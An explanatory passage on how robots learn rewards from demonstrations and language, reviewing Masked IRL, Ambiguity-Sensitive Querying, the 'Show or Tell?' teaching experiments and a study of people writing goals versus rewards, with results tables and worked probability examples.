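The incomplete instructions covered six preferences, to stay near or away from each of three objects. Half of the instructions left out the object ("Stay close") and half left out the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's answers included the correct instruction 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 42 per cent for picking one option at random, so the demonstrations helped.

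On preferences it had not trained on, Masked IRL with completed instructions had a win rate 21 per cent higher than the unmasked network with incomplete instructions. This slightly overstates the improvement, because Hwang and colleagues ran the completion step five times and trained on the most accurate set of answers, which would not be known in real use.

#### On a real arm

For the last test, two experts guided a real Franka arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Each learned reward was then used to choose a path from a fixed collection, for preferences that were not in its training data. *Regret* is how much worse the chosen path was than the best one available, according to the true reward. Compared with the network without a mask, Masked IRL cut regret by 45 per cent with the language model's masks and by 59 per cent with perfect ones.

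One instruction in this test, shown on the *Masked IRL* project page, was to stay close to the table and away from the person's face. The network without a mask often failed to do both, while Masked IRL did both and kept the cup upright. MIT AeroAstro reports that the robot also wiped a table and handed someone a bag of chips.

The researchers assigned preferences to the experts, which made it possible to compute regret. The experts' demonstrations were imperfect, as real ones are, but we don't know how well the method would work with people who have their own preferences and choose their own words.

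### A robot that says what it doesn't know

Masked IRL works with whatever the user happened to say. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), in which the robot instead works out which features the demonstrations left unclear, names them and asks for new demonstrations.

Imagine someone who guides a robot arm with a coffee cup past a laptop ten times. She always keeps the cup upright, but its distance from the laptop varies a lot. She may not care about the laptop, or she may care but have been too busy with the cup to think about it. To describe this, Merker and colleagues give each feature i two numbers. θᵢ is how much she cares about the feature, and βᵢ is how much attention she paid to it. The probability of a path is proportional to

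exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × value of feature i on that path).

The demonstrations depend only on the product of β and θ. If that product is zero for the laptop, the observer can't tell whether she didn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. The observer has a similar problem with the drivers who crossed patches of ice.

#### Finding the neglected features

ASQ assumes that people keep a feature fairly constant when they attend to it, and that it varies widely when they don't. The threshold for wide variation depends on the feature, so Merker and colleagues simulated a demonstrator for every possible combination of attended features and recorded how much each feature varied when a demonstrator attended to it and when she didn't.

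For any set H of features that she may have neglected, the rule is

P(H | observed variances) ∝ P(H) × Π P(variance of feature i | neglected if i is in H, attended to if not).

The robot asks about the most probable set. The product assumes the variances are independent once we know which features she neglected, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that real features are often correlated.

For example, suppose the laptop distance has a true variance of 1 when people attend to it and 4 when they don't, and that it follows a bell curve in both cases. If ten demonstrations have a variance of 3, the odds that she neglected the laptop rise by a factor of about 49. If they have a variance of 2, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.7, so the robot learns almost nothing about whether she neglected it.

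Merker and colleagues point out that demonstrations can also leave a feature unclear because it never changes, for instance if an obstacle always stands at the far edge of the table. Because such a feature has a very small variance, the rule would class it as one she had attended to, even if she had ignored it.

#### Learning from the answers

The robot then says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. It assumes that the person attended to this feature only in the new demonstrations and to the other features only in the original ones. For each group of demonstrations, the learning algorithm uses a high β for the features the person is assumed to have attended to and a low β for the rest. It then looks for the single set of preferences θ that best explains both groups.

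Merker and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm with a coffee cup, using four features: distance from the laptop, distance from the person, height above the table and uprightness. The simulated demonstrator neglected one or two features in ten initial demonstrations and then provided up to five more. ASQ did better than asking about random features, whichever feature the demonstrator had neglected, and came close to a version that was always given the right feature to ask about. Its advantage varied when the demonstrator neglected two features.

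When the neglected feature was height above the table, the learned reward did well before the robot asked any questions, because paths that were good for the other three features happened to be good for height too. A robot therefore doesn't always need to ask about a neglected feature.

In another test, the table also held an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. A language model first removed the features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task, so the robot didn't ask unnecessary questions about the fork. ASQ again matched or beat the random questions.

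These simulated demonstrators behaved exactly as the learning algorithm assumed. When the robot asked about the laptop, they attended only to the laptop.

#### The user study

Twelve people then taught a real Franka arm to carry a mug to the edge of a table. Merker and colleagues told them beforehand that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant gave demonstrations under three conditions:

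- The robot only asked for a demonstration.
- The robot first showed how it would do the task.
- The robot named the feature it was uncertain about, which was the distance from either the person or the laptop.

The score is the true reward of the paths with the highest learned reward, scaled so that the best and worst paths differ by 1. The table shows how much the score changed after three new demonstrations.

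| What the robot did first | Did learning allow for attention? | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | No | −0.018 |
| Showed its own attempt | No | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | No | −0.017 |
| Named the feature | Yes | +0.021 |

Merker and colleagues compare the last row with the first two and conclude that explanations lead to better rewards. The difference is statistically significant, though only about 4 per cent of the range. But the third row shows that naming the feature didn't help until the learning algorithm also accounted for attention. When they applied the same adjustment in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant.

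Most of the benefit therefore came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. This is roughly the opposite of what happened in the experiments with coloured tiles, where asking people to teach helped much more than telling the observer that they were teaching. Merker and colleagues reply that the adjustment is justified only if the robot has named the feature, because otherwise it can't know what the person was attending to. That seems right, and it makes the question useful even if the demonstrations that follow are no better. After watching the robot's attempt, participants often misjudged which feature was the problem.

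Participants didn't find the task less work when the robot named the feature. Five preferred that condition, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. Some who liked watching the robot said it gave them a specific path to correct.

Participants also interpreted the wording of the question differently. Some thought "uncertain about distance to the laptop" meant that they should show a safe working distance, so they moved the mug closer than before. Others kept it as far away as they could. In the task about the person, the standard deviation between participants on the named feature rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099. If the robot pooled these demonstrations and applied its own rule, it might infer that people had neglected the feature it had asked about.

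In the study, the robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test the detection rule. The participants also knew that all four features mattered, so none of them was indifferent, and we don't know whether the method can tell indifference from neglect in real people. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop may still avoid it carefully once a robot asks about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot could first ask whether the feature matters at all.

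### When teacher and learner see different things

The confusion about "distance to the laptop" is an example of a general weakness of language. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) tested what happens when a teacher and a learner don't perceive the same things.

Pairs of people played a game in which the learner had eight seconds to drive a robot around a screen and collect objects. Circles added points, squares subtracted them and triangles were worth nothing, while colour determined the size of the gain or loss. The learner saw shapes and colours but not values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either sent written messages or replayed the round while the learner watched.

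All the teachers could see what each object was worth, but only half of them could also see the shapes and colours. The table shows the learners' average scores for 164 pairs.

| | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also scored 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the shapes and colours didn't help on average. These teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which is useless in the next round because the objects have moved. Teachers who could see the features wrote about pink circles. Demonstrations worked equally well whether or not the teacher could see the features, because a teacher can collect the most valuable objects without knowing what they look like to the learner.

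But demonstrations conveyed less detail. If a teacher collects a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether it was valuable because it was pink, a circle, or both. Sumers and colleagues used a form of IRL to infer what each learner had come to value. Those who watched demonstrations tended to learn that circles were good. Only learners whose teachers could write about shapes and colours gave enough weight to the most valuable combination.

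*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) confirmed both results in larger experiments. Demonstrations worked well for simple rules, such as "blue is good". Language did better than demonstrations for rules that combined several features, and people who had watched demonstrations tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one. When the teachers couldn't see the features, language no longer had an advantage.

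These experiments hid the features only from the teacher. A learner who couldn't see colours would also struggle with demonstrations, since the teacher's choices would seem to follow no rule. A robot without the right concepts has the same problem, much like the observer who didn't know that Alice had overlooked the doors. So demonstrations are robust when the teacher doesn't know how the learner sees the world, but they can't give the learner a concept it lacks.

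Sumers and colleagues suggest starting with demonstrations to convey the general idea and then adding corrections in words. Masked IRL similarly combines the two, using the demonstration to supply what the words leave out.

### Asking people to write the reward

If words are precise enough, people might be able to specify the reward directly instead of giving a demonstration. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) tested how well non-experts can do this. Participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger, then had to specify an objective that would produce the same behaviour.

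In one format, people listed the facts that should be true at the end. In the other, they filled in a table of scores for taking each action while each fact was true. Rani and colleagues expected people to find the first format, goals, easier to get right. The researchers ran the study once and then tried two variations.

| Version | Participants | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
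| Original | 15 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlight facts that stop being true | 5 | 73% | 67% |
| Suitcase task only, with scores for facts and not actions | 15 | 67% | 67% |

In the original version, people often listed things that were true only in the middle of the video. For example, they included "the robot is holding the suitcase" although the robot puts it down at the end, which made the goal impossible to achieve. Highlighting the changes largely fixed this. Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts specify rewards about as well as goals. Participants still found goals easier, and in the original version they averaged 82 seconds to specify a goal and 149 to specify a reward.

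In a separate test, 15 other people read an objective and picked the video that matched it. They were right 93 per cent of the time for goals and 91 per cent for rewards, so people seem to understand a written reward much better than they can write one.

A reward counted as correct if it reproduced the behaviour in the video. As the earlier examples showed, many different rewards can do that. Most of the correct ones had more non-zero scores than necessary, and about a fifth also allowed other behaviour that was just as good. Two participants could both be correct and still disagree about what the robot should do in another building.

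The participants were also explaining someone else's behaviour, which amounts to doing IRL by hand. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well people can put their own wishes into numbers. The tasks were small, with six or seven facts, four or five actions and no chance events. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

### What words add and what they take for granted

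Words can distinguish between rewards that no demonstration in a given environment could. If the woman in the park says "I just like the trees", a mask links her words directly to parts of the state. The observer can then mark the friend as irrelevant, which leaves only the reward for the trees. Jeon and colleagues' method couldn't do this because it linked her words only to routes.

This works only if her words depend on her reward in the way the observer assumes. For example, she may mention the trees because she would rather not talk about the friend.

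The observer also needs the right list of features. Suppose some important papers lie next to the laptop, and the user says "Stay away" because she doesn't want coffee on them. The papers aren't among Masked IRL's 19 numbers, so the language model will probably choose the laptop. The robot will then protect the laptop, even if someone moves it, and drip coffee on the papers. ASQ can't ask about the papers either, since it only chooses among features it already has.

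Even when the list of features is complete, a language model still has to guess which one she means. It has learned from a lot of text in which people say what they want, so it is a plausible source of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. But these assumptions describe people in general and may not fit the person the robot serves.

Suppose the user lifts the mug high and steers it around the laptop while saying "Stay away". The model estimates a 90 per cent chance that she means the laptop and a 10 per cent chance that she means the table. Later, someone removes the laptop and she still lifts the mug high, which is 20 times as likely if she meant the table. An observer who kept the original laptop-to-table odds of 9 to 1 would update them to 9 to 20, making the table more likely. That update would be impossible if the observer had accepted the model's best guess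 and deleted the table from the reward. Hwang and colleagues suggest that future versions should estimate how uncertain each mask is.

ASQ's filter has the same weakness. It keeps a feature only if a typical person would expect trouble from ignoring it. Someone with a severe apple allergy may want her mug kept well away from the apple, but the robot will never ask her about it.
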